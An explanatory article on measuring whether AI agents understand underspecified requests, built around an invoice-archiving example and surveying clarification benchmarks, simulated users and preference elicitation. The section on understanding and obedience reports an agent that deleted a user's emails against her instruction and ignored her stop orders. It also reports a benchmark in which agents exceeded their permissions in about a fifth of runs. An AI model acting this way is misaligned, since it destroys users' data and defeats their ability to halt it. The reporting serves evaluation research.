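# Measuring how completely an AI has understood a request before it acts

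## Why understanding is measured apart from performance

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as opening files, running commands and sending messages. People instruct agents in ordinary language, which leaves things out, so an agent can competently do a task that nobody wanted. Measuring an agent's understanding means finding out how closely the task it is about to do matches the task the user had in mind.

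The *request* is what the user said or wrote to the agent. The *intent* is the outcome the user wants, including anything the request leaves unsaid. A *specification* is a written account of the intent, in words, examples or formal conditions. A *gap* is a detail that matters to the outcome and is missing, ambiguous or contradictory in the request.

An office worker might tell an agent, "Clear the old invoices out of the shared folder," without stating four things they have in mind.

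| Gap | What the user wants | What an agent might assume | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| What "old" means | From before this tax year | More than 90 days old | 0.6 |
| What "clear out" means | Archive, never delete | Delete | 1.0 |
| Unpaid invoices | Leave them in place | Treat them like the rest | 0.8 |
| A client in dispute | Leave that client's folder alone | Treat it like the rest | 0.6 |

The weights reflect how much each detail matters to this user. Archiving has the highest weight because a deleted invoice may be gone for good, whereas anyone can move a wrongly archived one back. The weights add up to 3.0, so an agent that understands everything except the archiving rule scores 2.0 out of 3.0, or two thirds, even though it is about to destroy the company's records. The total is useful for comparing agents, but anyone deciding whether to let an agent start should also look at the four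 details separately.

### What the finished task leaves open

Checking only an agent's final result can miss a misunderstanding. Suppose a user wants an agent to archive the invoices in a folder, except unpaid ones and any from a client in dispute. If the folder contains neither this month, an agent that never considered those exceptions still leaves it exactly as the user wanted and gets full marks. Next month a client is late to pay, the user makes the same request, and the same agent archives an invoice that the accounts team is still chasing.

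Agents can pass a task without being told its full goal. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 underspecified variants of tasks from three benchmarks, with and without the missing information. A task counted as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On tasks with unclear goals from MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, agents passed 80% when given the full instructions and 40% when they never learned the missing goal. Allowing three attempts makes passing easier, and some of the passes without the goal may reflect sound inference from context rather than luck, but the pass rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

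Failures are just as hard to interpret. On TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, the same agents passed at most 29% of tasks in any group, and none in one group, even when their instructions were complete. Those were models from late 2025, and current ones would presumably do better. The low scores probably weren't due to misunderstanding, since Gulati and colleagues point to difficulties such as navigating a web interface.

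An agent can fail at the invoice task in the same two ways. One agent knows all four details but misreads the dates on a batch of scanned invoices and archives forty from the current tax year. Another reads every date correctly but thinks "old" means more than 90 days. The resulting errors look much the same, so nobody can tell from the folder alone whether an agent needs a better date reader or should have asked what "old" meant.

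Skill can also make a misunderstanding more harmful. If an agent takes "clear out" to mean "delete", a skilled agent will delete more of the files than a clumsy one would. To distinguish understanding from skill, an evaluator needs a separate measure of what the agent thinks the task is. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), for example, probes the assistant's belief in a separate conversation thread.

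### How often it happens

The largest body of evidence comes from chatbots. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai, sampled between 25 April and 9 May 2026. They found friction, meaning anything that impedes or slows the user's progress, in 49.7% of them. The most common pattern, in 42.0% of the conversations with friction, was a vague request that the model then misread. Another 18.8% were due to a vague request alone. The model's own failings, mainly limits of capability and made-up facts, accounted for 38.6%.

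Those percentages apply only to the half of the conversations that ran into trouble. Of all the conversations, roughly 21% contained a vague request that the model misread, and about 30% had trouble with a vague request as a root cause.

The 21% figure is reliable only as an order of magnitude. A language model labelled the conversations, which the Stanford team never saw for privacy reasons. The team tuned each labelling question on ten public conversations, revising it until agreement with their own labels rose from 56% to 100%. This is a weak test because the sample was small and was also used for the tuning. Anthropic (2026), describing the programme that supplied the data, warns that a poorly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. The definition of friction is also broad enough to include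 useful clarification, and the measure may miss users who are satisfied with an answer to the wrong question.

The same data suggest why gaps are so common. The most frequent rating for users' wording was 2, on a scale that starts at "vague, high-level goals", and the average rating for high-stakes tasks was only about a fifth higher than for trivial ones. Users can fix misunderstandings in chat, and in 78.7% of the conversations with friction they took active steps to do so, most often by correcting the misunderstanding directly. They can't do this while they are away from an agent that is working, and Shao and colleagues had no data from Anthropic's agent products.

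*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to what the agent had done. The agent had misread what the developer wanted in 26.95% of the episodes, broken a rule the developer had stated in 38.33%, and attempted the right thing but written faulty code in 17.82%. An episode can carry more than one label. These categories roughly correspond to failures of understanding, obedience and skill, which a pass-or-fail score would not distinguish.

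Most of the misreadings were sensible. When a developer asked for pagination and wanted numbered pages, an agent built a page that scrolls forever. Tang and colleagues traced 44.10% of the misreadings to a consequential gap in the user's request. Here too, a language model assigned the labels. It matched human experts 84% of the time on the form of the failure but only 72% on its cause, so the breakdown by cause is less reliable than the breakdown by form.

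### Why the measurement comes before the action

The simplest reason to measure an AI's understanding before it acts is that some actions can't be undone. The coding data support this reason less than one might expect, since only 11 of the 16,118 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse, and in 90.50% the developer lost nothing beyond effort and trust. Where version control can restore every file, letting the agent try and then correcting it may well be the easiest way to test its understanding.

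But those developers were watching, and 91.49% of the problems recorded as resolved in the log were fixed only after the developer pushed back. The eleven bad cases include an agent that rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. An unsupervised agent with permission to delete files in a shared folder is closer to those eleven cases than to the rest.

The other reason is that later steps build on earlier ones. Gulati and colleagues tested this by supplying the missing information partway through the run, in a message that read as if the user had just remembered it. On MCP-Atlas, agents that received the goal after 10% of the expected actions passed 78% of tasks, almost as many as agents that had it from the start. The pass rate was 50% when the goal arrived 30% of the way through and 44% when it arrived halfway. At 70% of the way through, the agent had already spent most of its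 actions on a different task, and the pass rate was 39%, no better than if it had never received the goal.

This is the steepest curve in their results, and it rests on only 18 task-model pairs. On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair real software, supplying the goal 90% of the way through still raised the pass rate from 46% to 71%. On TheAgentCompany, timing made no reliable difference because the agents mostly failed regardless of what information they had. On MCP-Atlas, the benefit faded more slowly when the missing information was which data to use. Gulati and colleagues suggest that agents can partly make up for such a gap by exploring.

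An agent can learn more about a request by looking at the files involved, so "before it acts" is best read as before the first step that changes something. For example, an agent that lists the contents of a shared folder may find a subfolder named "In dispute" and work out for itself what to do with it. An evaluator who quizzes the agent before it has looked at anything will mark it down for not knowing something it was about to learn.

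### Understanding and obedience

An agent may also understand an instruction and then not follow it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent connected to her email, to go through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The agent started deleting anyway. It continued after she sent several orders to stop from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it and killed its processes.

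When she later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to screenshots quoted in Landymore's *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*.

Yue says the agent lost her rule, which she had given only in the chat, through what engineers call compaction. Without that explanation, its behavior would look like pure disobedience, because the request was clear on the point that mattered and the agent could repeat the rule. The setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox, as Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, but her real inbox was far larger and triggered compaction. A language model can take in only so much text at once, so when a long session fills that space, the software compresses the earlier material and loses detail. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox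 of Meta's AI Alignment director* likens this to saving a photograph as a JPEG.

If she is right, the rule had dropped out of the text the model was working from, so the agent neither misread it nor defied it. "I remember" would then be very weak evidence that the agent had the rule available when it acted, because her question had just put the rule back into that text.

This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Losing the first instruction does not explain why the agent ignored orders to stop that arrived while it was deleting emails. Readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in "stop" command, but the messages in her screenshots all contained other words. She had also removed the "be proactive" lines she could find in the agent's configuration files, but wrote that she might have missed one and hadn't figured that part out. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes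 the compaction account to Yue and reports only that the agent "reportedly tried to delete" her emails.

This agent would probably have passed a test of understanding. Asked at the outset whether it was allowed to delete anything without approval, it would almost certainly have said no. But a good score reflects only what the agent understands at one moment and under one set of conditions. A good score on a small inbox is weak evidence of how well the agent will understand the request when working on a large one, so it makes sense to test at full size and to ask again just before the first deletion. If a wrong deletion would be serious, it is safer not to give the agent permission to delete at all, however well it scores.

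Agents that are better at finishing tasks also don't seem to be better at staying within their instructions. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports on AuthorizationBench, an October 2026 benchmark from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon that gives agents real opportunities to exceed what the user has allowed. Agents did so in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and the correlation between finishing tasks and overstepping was zero across 24 combinations of model, software and reasoning effort. Vague instructions were among the triggers, so misunderstanding explains some of the oversteps but not all of them.

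### Ways to measure it

The most direct method is to show the agent invoices it has never discussed with the user and ask it to predict what the user would want done with each. The agent can also restate the request in its own words for the user to confirm or correct. A stricter restatement turns the request into tests that a computer can run, such as checking that every unpaid invoice is still in the folder. If the evaluator can list the tasks the user might have meant, entropy measures how widely the agent's belief is spread over them; it is zero when the agent is certain. The agent can estimate the probability that it has understood correctly, and the evaluator can compare these estimates with how often it was right over many tasks. The evaluator can also start from a complete specification, hide a detail such as the dispute, and count how often the agent notices that something is missing.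 The agent's own report that it understands enough to begin is the easiest signal to obtain, but evaluators need to check it against evidence from outside the agent before relying on it.

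## Choosing what to compare the agent's understanding with

To judge whether an agent has understood a request, an evaluator needs a *reference* to score its understanding against. This could be the user's own verdicts or a complete specification that the agent never sees. Choosing a reference is hard because "what the user wants" can mean what the user has in mind now, what they would say if asked about each case, or what they would endorse after seeing the result.

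These can differ even for a single invoice. Suppose a supplier dated an invoice one week before the tax year began, and the office paid it two weeks later. The client isn't in dispute and nothing is outstanding. The office worker who asked for the clear-out has never thought about an invoice like this, so nothing they have in mind determines whether it should be archived. If the agent asked, they would probably glance at the date and say "archive it". Two months later, the accountant finds a payment in this year's bank statement with no matching invoice, and the office worker wishes the agent had left it in the folder.

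Suppose a user would say to archive an invoice but would later endorse a different action. Whether an agent that plans to archive it has "understood" the request depends on which of the two the evaluator compares the plan with.

The method of measurement largely determines whether the evaluator learns what the user has in mind, what they would say if asked, or what they would endorse. A user who checks the agent's restatement compares it with what they have in mind, so an unusual invoice doesn't come up unless the agent mentions it. Asking the user to judge particular invoices shows what they would say, including about cases they had never considered. To find out what the user would endorse, the evaluator has to show them a result. In the user study *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants gave an assistant a request, and some also answered its clarifying questions. They then read a response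 and could either mark which of three paragraphs, each covering one decision, they wanted changed before using it, or choose to use the response as it was.

This records endorsement decision by decision, but only in the first minutes. It also requires a finished response, which an evaluator measuring before the action doesn't have. The nearest substitute is a preview, such as a list of every file the agent would move and where it would go. A preview would reveal that an agent was about to archive the disputed client's folder. It probably wouldn't prevent the invoice mistake in the example, because that mistake only becomes visible when the accountant looks for the invoice.

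### How OpenAI handles the difference

AI developers face the same choice when they decide what a model should aim for. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, and made faithfulness to human intent the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models must go beyond "just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". The revised spec treats instructions as evidence of what the user values, ordinarily the clearest available. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how earlier conversations, memories and other context should also inform the model's view of what people intend and prefer.

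OpenAI's revised Model Spec directly addresses the gap between what users ask for and what they would endorse. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that uses the example of an angry email the sender might regret. According to the passage, the model should consider how the user would react to a consequence they have overlooked, and may raise it, but should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual view as "a decision the user has already made".

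Under that rule, an agent that foresees the accountant's problem should mention it and then do what the user says. An evaluator can likewise score the agent's plan against what the user would say, and separately record whether the agent warned about anything the user might regret. An agent that leaves the invoice where it is without telling the user may be right about the accountant, but giving it full marks would reward it for overruling the user.

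The Spec is a statement of aims. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's concession that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. An evaluator most needs difficult cases, because any sensible reading of a request gives the same answer on the easy ones.

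### Scoring the share of details recovered

An evaluator can turn a written specification into a score. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) does this for requests to generate images. A language model splits a full description into small details and gives each one a weight between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no check, such as "Is the car red?" The researchers hide some of the details, and another model writes a natural-sounding request from the rest. The assistant asks its questions and then writes out its interpretation of what the user wants. A judge model then runs the checks for the hidden details on what the assistant wrote.

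Share recovered = total weight of the hidden details that pass ÷ total weight of all the hidden details

In the invoice task, all four details are hidden, and their weights add up to 3.0. Suppose an agent has worked out that "old" means before this tax year (0.6) and that "clear out" means archive (1.0), but knows nothing about unpaid invoices or the dispute. It scores 1.6/3.0, or 53%.

The formula leaves out whatever the request already stated, because any competent agent would pick that up. Suppose the specification also included "only this folder" and "only invoices", both stated in the request and each with a weight of 1.0. Scored on the whole specification, the same agent would get 3.6/5.0, or 72%. The extra 19 points would come only from reading the request.

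An agent can also raise its score by guessing well. When the researchers allowed no questions, their untrained assistant, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, still recovered 14.8% of the hidden details from the request alone. With one question per hidden detail and a patient simulated user, it recovered 27.7%, so asking added only about 13 points. Training the model to ask better questions raised its score to 78.2%. The run without questions is needed to tell how much of each score came from asking.

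### Who sets the weights, and what the list leaves out

In that study a language model set the weights, and they made very little difference. Scores with and without weights correlated at 0.985 or above and ranked every condition identically, so Pranav M R and colleagues report the unweighted version. This supports using unweighted scores to compare assistants over many image descriptions with up to 15 hidden details each.

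It is much less reassuring for one task with four details. With weights, the agent that misses only the archiving rule scores two thirds, as before, and one that misses only the dispute scores 80%. Without weights, both score 75%, so the scores don't show which mistake is more dangerous. For a single task, the person a mistake would harm should set the weights before seeing any agent's answers.

Weighting the details doesn't help if the list is missing one. The office worker's four details don't cover invoices paid after the tax year began. An agent that knows all four details scores 100% but still archives the invoice the accountant needs. If the missing detail should have a weight of 1.0, the score should be 3.0/4.0, or 75%. A more careful agent that asked about payment dates would get no credit, and its question would look wasted.

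Omissions are less of a problem with image descriptions, because anyone who suspects one can check the photograph. The researchers used DOCCI, a collection of photographs with very detailed descriptions written by people. From a subset of 2,000, they kept the 479 that broke down into at least 20 details. An office request has no photograph to check, so the evaluator has to find omissions another way, for example by collecting the user's verdicts on real invoices and looking for any that the list doesn't explain.

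### A trial with people

Pranav M R and colleagues also tested the trained assistant in a preregistered trial with 76 people. Each person did three sessions with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one, for a total of 456 sessions. In each session, the participant looked at a target image and wrote a prompt to recreate it. The assistant then asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, and the participant could stop answering whenever they liked.

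| Average per session | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words of dialogue | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity, final description to reference description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Gain in similarity, generated image to target image | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

Similarity here is a score, with a maximum of 1, that a separate model computes by comparing two texts or images. The gains are small in absolute terms, partly because participants' prompts were already detailed (median 74 words). The trained assistant still roughly doubled the gains while asking for fewer answers. It had no significant advantage in sessions where people answered at most one question, so the benefit probably came from the conversation rather than from better guesses.

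The trial supports the share-of-details score only indirectly. Training on the score led to better images for real people, but the score itself could not be computed in the trial because participants wrote their own prompts, so there was no known set of hidden details. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that a higher score may not mean a more satisfied user.

The participants also had an unusually clear idea of what they wanted because, unlike the office worker, they had a target picture they could look at throughout. What they had in mind, what they would say if asked and what they would endorse therefore all matched that picture.

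### Four places to get a reference

| Source | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The real user | Can speak for their own intent, including cases no list covers | Expensive, gets tired, and sometimes contradicts their own stated rules |
| A complete task with parts removed | The evaluator knows exactly what is missing and can rerun the test cheaply | Contains only what its author thought to write down |
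| Expert annotators | Know what usually matters in the field | Don't know this user's circumstances |
| A simulated user | Can answer thousands of agents' questions | Knows only its script, and may not answer the way people do |

An accountant could tell the evaluator that the office must never delete its invoices, but would not know that one client is in dispute. Annotators are therefore better at judging how serious a gap is than at filling it. OR-Clarify, a 2026 benchmark for optimisation problems, withholds parts of a problem and has annotators grade how much each part matters. If the reference is a set of conditions that a computer can check, someone must also confirm that they match the user's intent.

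Most benchmarks combine two of these sources. They remove parts of a complete task and give the full version to a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the person and answers the agent's questions. This design is easy to run and repeat, but it works only as well as the simulation. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* also checks its simulated user, but the most detailed comparison with real people comes from a benchmark about planning.

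### Do simulated users behave like people?

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026; not the group that studied coding sessions) introduces Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and rostering nurses. The agent gets a request and some incomplete records. A real or simulated user knows facts about the day that the records lack, such as that one driver must be back by 10:00. The agent can ask about specific drivers, vehicles or other items before it submits a plan. If the user rejects the plan, the agent can revise it twice.

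Nineteen people played the party that had the facts, in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks. The researchers compared their 321 replies with those of an ordinary simulated user, a language model given the same facts and a single prompt. The largest difference appeared after the agent had submitted a wrong plan. People rejected the plan or hinted at a problem without stating the correcting fact in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for the simulated user.

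A simulated user can make a task easier by volunteering information that a real person would leave the agent to find out. A manager might say only "no, that won't work", where a simulated user might say "no, driver one has to be back by ten". The agent's final plans were impossible to carry out slightly more often with people (7.6%) than with the simulated user (6.1%), but its first plans were impossible less often with people (32.9%) than with the simulated user (48.5%). So this simulator didn't simply make the tasks easier, although Tang, Fan and colleagues cite several earlier comparisons in which over-cooperative simulators inflated agents' success.

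The 43% figure might also be different for real dispatchers and head nurses, which the participants were not. The participants read the facts from notes, the software could show them whether a plan worked, and the researchers had asked them to answer only questions about specific items. A real dispatcher might volunteer more because they care about the deliveries, or less because they are busy.

### Recalibrating the simulator

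The researchers then built a second simulated user, CalOp, which leaves fewer decisions to the language model. For each reply, ordinary code first uses the rates observed in real participants to choose at random whether to accept, reject, hint or correct, how long the reply should be, and how many facts it may contain. A language model then picks out the facts that the agent literally asks about in its message. In a second call, the model writes the reply, using real replies from other tasks as examples of style.

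| | People | Ordinary simulator | CalOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds the fact after a wrong plan | 43% | 7% | 48% |
| Average difference from people on 11 measures | – | 0.395 | 0.213 |
| Wrong or invented answers | – | 0% | 1.1% |
| Final plans that were optimal | 81.5% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| Final plans that could be carried out | 91.5% | 93.9% | 92.4% |

CalOp's replies look much more like people's, but its effect on the agent isn't clearly an improvement. The share of optimal final plans was closer to the human figure with the ordinary simulator, while the share of workable plans was closer with CalOp. With only 22 tasks, the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the data don't show which simulator is the better stand-in for people if only the agent's final results matter.

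The comparison of replies is also somewhat biased in CalOp's favor. Nine of the nineteen participants supplied the data for tuning it, and the 11-measure comparison pools their replies with the other ten participants'. Tang, Fan and colleagues also tried several earlier versions on the same measures before choosing this one, and they say that the pooled figure is not a held-out test. A cleaner check would compare CalOp only with people who had no part in building it.

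Many benchmarks don't calibrate their simulated users against real ones. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for delegating tasks to agents that use tools, uses a handwritten prompt to simulate a "lazy, passive" user. Under this prompt, the language model playing the user may correct the agent in specified situations but never has to, and should prefer silence or a short acknowledgement when the situation is ambiguous. This avoids an over-helpful simulated user but may make it too passive, and nobody can measure by how much without recordings of real users.

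In the image study, Pranav M R and colleagues imitated impatience by making their simulated users stop answering at a random point, using a formula whose main parameter they set by judgement. Real participants, however, answered fewer questions when the assistant was better. The researchers suspect that people stop once they feel they have got their meaning across, which a random stopping point can't reproduce. Training with the impatient simulated users brought no clear benefit, even when the assistant later faced impatient simulated users.

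Yet the assistant trained on patient simulated users did help real people. An unrealistic simulator can still be good enough for training an agent, or for finding large differences between agents. On 24 Ask2Decide tasks with one model, 14 first plans were unworkable with the ordinary simulator and 16 with CalOp. When the agent had all the facts from the start, only one or two were unworkable with either simulator. That difference is large enough to show up with both. A claim that one agent understands 5% more than another might depend on the choice of simulator, so anyone making it should repeat at least part of the test with people.

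### Finding the facts that change the best plan

Ask2Decide also calculates which details matter instead of relying on judgement. It uses a solver, a program that finds the best plan for a fully stated problem, to work out how much worse the plan would be without knowing each hidden fact.

Every plan has a loss. The loss is 1 if the plan can't be carried out, and otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. For each hidden fact the solver considers two versions of the problem, one where the fact holds and one where it doesn't. It then looks for the single plan whose worse result across the two versions is as good as possible. The loss of that plan in its worse version is the fact's *regret*:

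Regret = the smallest achievable value of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it doesn't)

A regret of zero means that the same plan is best either way, so asking about the fact can't improve the decision. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe unchanged, so its regret is zero. The true price of maltose changes the best recipe, and its regret is 0.093.

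Regret also depends on what else the agent knows. In a task about shared rides, the records list vehicle 1's return deadline as 11:40, but the actual deadline is 10:00. For an agent that has only the records, the regret of not knowing this is 0.353. If the agent knows every other hidden fact, that regret drops to 0.007. The regret of not knowing that each ride is limited to 25 minutes instead rises from zero to 0.141.

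In the invoice example, regret can differ greatly from the user's weights. Suppose that deleting the files when the user wanted them archived is a total loss of 1, and that archiving them when the user wanted them deleted is a minor nuisance of 0.1. The safest plan is to archive, which loses at most 0.1, so the regret is 0.1. The archiving rule has the highest weight of the four details, yet a cautious agent loses little by not knowing it. The weight is the right number for scoring whether the agent has understood, while regret is the right one for judging whether it should have asked.

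To check whether agents seek facts that matter, Tang, Fan and colleagues pair some of these facts with "twins", which have the same form but zero regret. In the ride task, vehicle 2 also has an earlier return time than the records give, but this doesn't affect the best plan. Three of the four models tested learned 39–52% of the relevant facts and 32–41% of the twins before their first plan. The fourth asked almost nothing. The preference for relevant facts disappeared on the 17 largest tasks with exact solutions, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

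Counting the hidden details recovered would have given the agents the same credit for both kinds. But the method only works for problems that a solver can state and solve, and few office requests qualify. An evaluator can still borrow the idea by leaving a few unimportant details out of the test request, such as whether to archive the invoices in date order, and checking whether the agent uses its questions on them.

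### When the intent moves

The reference has been fixed so far, but users also change their minds, sometimes because of the agent's own questions. Suppose the agent asks whether to archive one supplier's invoices, which reminds the office worker of an upcoming audit. The worker now wants to keep all of last year's invoices in the folder, but answers "yes, archive that supplier's from before last year" and doesn't mention the other suppliers. An evaluator who wrote down the worker's intent that morning would give full marks to an agent that archives the other suppliers' invoices from last year, even though the worker now wants to keep them.

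*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this problem, Drift-Bench++, which adapts existing tests in online shopping, retail service and airline service. Each task starts with a request that misstates the simulated user's intent or leaves part of it out. Two language models must independently identify the same discrepancy, and the researchers then run both versions of the task to confirm that the discrepancy affects the result as it should.

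During the conversation, the user's intent may change to another from a prepared set. This can happen when the user's patience drops below a threshold, or when the agent's question touches on something the user could reconsider. Each question uses up some of the user's limited patience, and a rejected proposal uses up more. The user doesn't announce the new intent in full. All changes come from one fixed pool, so asking more questions doesn't expose an agent to more changes.

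With changes switched on, an agent that asked no questions succeeded in 52.5% of shopping tasks, and the best method reached 58.0%. Asking helped more in retail service, where success rose from 49.9% to 71.6%. With the changes switched off and everything else the same, success was higher across the methods. The changes reduced success less for methods that were better at clarifying.

The benchmark records the user's earlier intent, so it can identify *stale* failures, in which the agent delivers what the user used to want. In the shopping tasks, the rate of these failures ranged from 4.4% to 9.7%, depending on the method. The method with the lowest rate also had the lowest success rate, 45.6%, so a low rate of stale failures can mean that an agent fails in other ways.

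Zhang and colleagues also examined 16,596 sessions from an agent platform in commercial use. Among the sessions on which their judges strictly agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between the request and the intent, and every type of change in the benchmark appeared. The sessions with a mismatch took more tool calls and received lower scores. This is good evidence that the problem exists outside the laboratory. The evidence that the simulated users change their minds as people do is weaker. Independent judges could tell the five simulated personalities apart at rates well above chance, which shows that the personalities are distinct but not that they are realistic.

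A user who seems to have changed their mind may only be stating something they already wanted. Suppose the office worker, when asked, tells the agent to "keep last year's invoices for the audit". If the worker would have said the same that morning, the intent was already there, but if the auditor telephoned at noon, it is new. The transcript can look identical either way, but only in the first situation could the agent have done better by asking sooner. To tell the two apart, an evaluator can record the user's verdicts on a few cases at the start, ask about the same cases again just before the agent acts, and find out why any verdict changed. The evaluator should then compare the agent's plan with the later verdicts, since those describe what the user wants when the agent moves the files.

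## Predicting the user's verdict on cases the agent has not seen

An evaluator can ask the agent to predict the office worker's verdicts on new invoices without a list of gaps, so this test can catch a misunderstanding that nobody thought to write down.

The procedure has five steps:

1. The agent learns the intent as it normally would, by reading the request, looking through the folder and asking questions.
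2. The evaluator freezes what the agent has learned. In practice this means saving the conversation and giving each test case to a fresh copy of the agent, which has the conversation but none of the other cases.
3. The evaluator presents *held-out cases*, which nobody showed or discussed while the agent was learning. For each invoice, the agent gives a probability to every possible verdict: archive, delete or leave in place.
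4. The user judges the same invoices without seeing the agent's predictions.
5. The evaluator scores the agreement. The simplest score counts a prediction as right if the agent gave its highest probability to the user's actual verdict.

The list of verdicts in step 3 needs care, because if the only options were "clear out" and "leave", an agent that was about to delete everything could score 100%.

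Step 4 keeps the user from going along with the agent. In *Is That Clear?*, 180 people each received three responses, two of which broke a requirement stated in the scenario. People who had first answered two clarifying questions accepted 52% of the faulty responses unchanged, while people who had answered none accepted 39%. Those who had answered questions accepted 60% of the responses with an error in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% of the responses with an error elsewhere. A user who reviews an agent's predictions after a good conversation may likewise approve verdicts they would not have given on their own.

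### Where the test comes from

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of test for language models that question their users. Its approach is called generative active task elicitation (GATE). Each of the 388 participants had five minutes to convey their preferences in one of three areas: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses.

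Most participants answered questions from GPT-4, which were either yes-or-no, open-ended or about invented edge cases. Others wrote a paragraph describing what they wanted or, for articles only, labelled examples from an existing collection. Everyone then judged a set of held-out cases, and GPT-4 predicted those judgements from what each participant had provided.

Li and colleagues scored GPT-4 by the probability it gave to the user's actual answer. If it gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the user said yes and 0.2 when the user said no. They tracked how far this score rose above its starting value minute by minute, so a method that learned quickly scored higher than one that reached the same point later.

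This metric is easy to interpret, but it rewards overconfidence. Suppose people say yes to a certain kind of article 70% of the time. A model that answers 0.7 averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while a model that always answers 1.0 averages 0.70. Squared error doesn't have this flaw, so an evaluator who cares about calibration should report it too.

GPT-4's questions improved its predictions in all three areas, although for email addresses only the invented edge cases produced a statistically significant gain. The comparison with user-written paragraphs was closer, with the questions doing better in 6 of 10 comparisons on the final score and 7 of 10 when speed also counted. Yes-or-no questions did better in every area. The advantages over the alternatives were significant only for articles and email addresses. With about 30 people per method, the study was too small to settle whether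 there was an advantage on the moral question.

Written descriptions can also work well. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024), 37 non-programmers built personal content filters, and describing the filter to a language model worked better than labelling examples or writing rules. Participants had trouble refining their filters with each of the three methods.

GPT-4 predicted participants' verdicts on email addresses slightly less accurately from their paragraphs than from no information. This may be noise, but some people had described rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address "should finish with .com or co.uk" and then accepted user@domain.edu. This person would probably have confirmed the rule if someone had read it back to them. People who wrote paragraphs also overestimated how much they had covered. For articles, their average rating of their own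 coverage fell from 5.3 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale after they saw the test cases.

Li and colleagues also replaced the participants with GPT-4 playing invented personas. The methods that worked better on personas generally worked better on people for articles and email addresses, but not for moral judgements. A typical moral persona was one line, such as "You subscribe to a Kantian code of ethics", but real people probably don't judge the theft of bread by a single principle.

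Some successors have relied on simulated users anyway. *TO-GATE* (2025), which trains a model to ask better questions, used conversations generated by GPT-4 and lists this as a limitation. *BED-LLM* (2025) chose questions about film tastes for 200 simulated users and produced better-rated recommendations than simpler methods. This is reasonable evidence about films, but much weaker evidence about an office where the right verdict depends on a dispute that no simulated user's persona would include.

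*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) is a successor with real people; Andreas also worked on GATE. The 899 participants each made 20 choices between two films or two responses to a moral dilemma. The researchers fitted a model to each person's choices and measured how well it predicted choices not used in the fitting. Some participants also saw the model's inferences in words, for example that they like emotionally deep films, and could keep or remove each one.

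These corrections raised accuracy on moral dilemmas by 4.5 percentage points. On films they made no significant difference (−0.7 points), yet participants clearly preferred the corrected summary of their taste. An evaluator who had only asked people which summary described them better would have reported an improvement that didn't appear in the predictions. Letting participants adjust each inference on a five-step scale did raise accuracy on films, by 2.6 points.

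### Choosing cases on which readings disagree

Most of the invoices in the folder make poor test cases. A paid, three-year-old invoice from a client who isn't in dispute is old on any reading of the request. If 90% of the folder looks like this, an agent that misjudges all the remaining invoices still scores 90%, and one that gets half of them right scores 95%.

Edge cases, on which plausible readings disagree, separate agents much better. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, provide a way to rank them. It comes from Bayesian experimental design, the theory of choosing the experiment that should teach the most. The value of a question is the entropy of the belief before the answer, minus the average entropy afterwards. If there are N equally likely readings, and answer *a* would leave nₐ of them standing, then:

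Expected gain = log N − Σ (nₐ ÷ N) × log nₐ

The gain is largest when the answers divide the readings into equal groups. The best yes-or-no question therefore eliminates half of the readings, whichever answer the user gives.

Suppose the agent already knows to archive rather than delete. It still doesn't know what "old" means, what to do with unpaid invoices, or what to do about the dispute. If each of these has two possible answers, the request has eight possible readings. Base-2 logarithms give the gain in bits, where each bit gained halves the number of possible readings.

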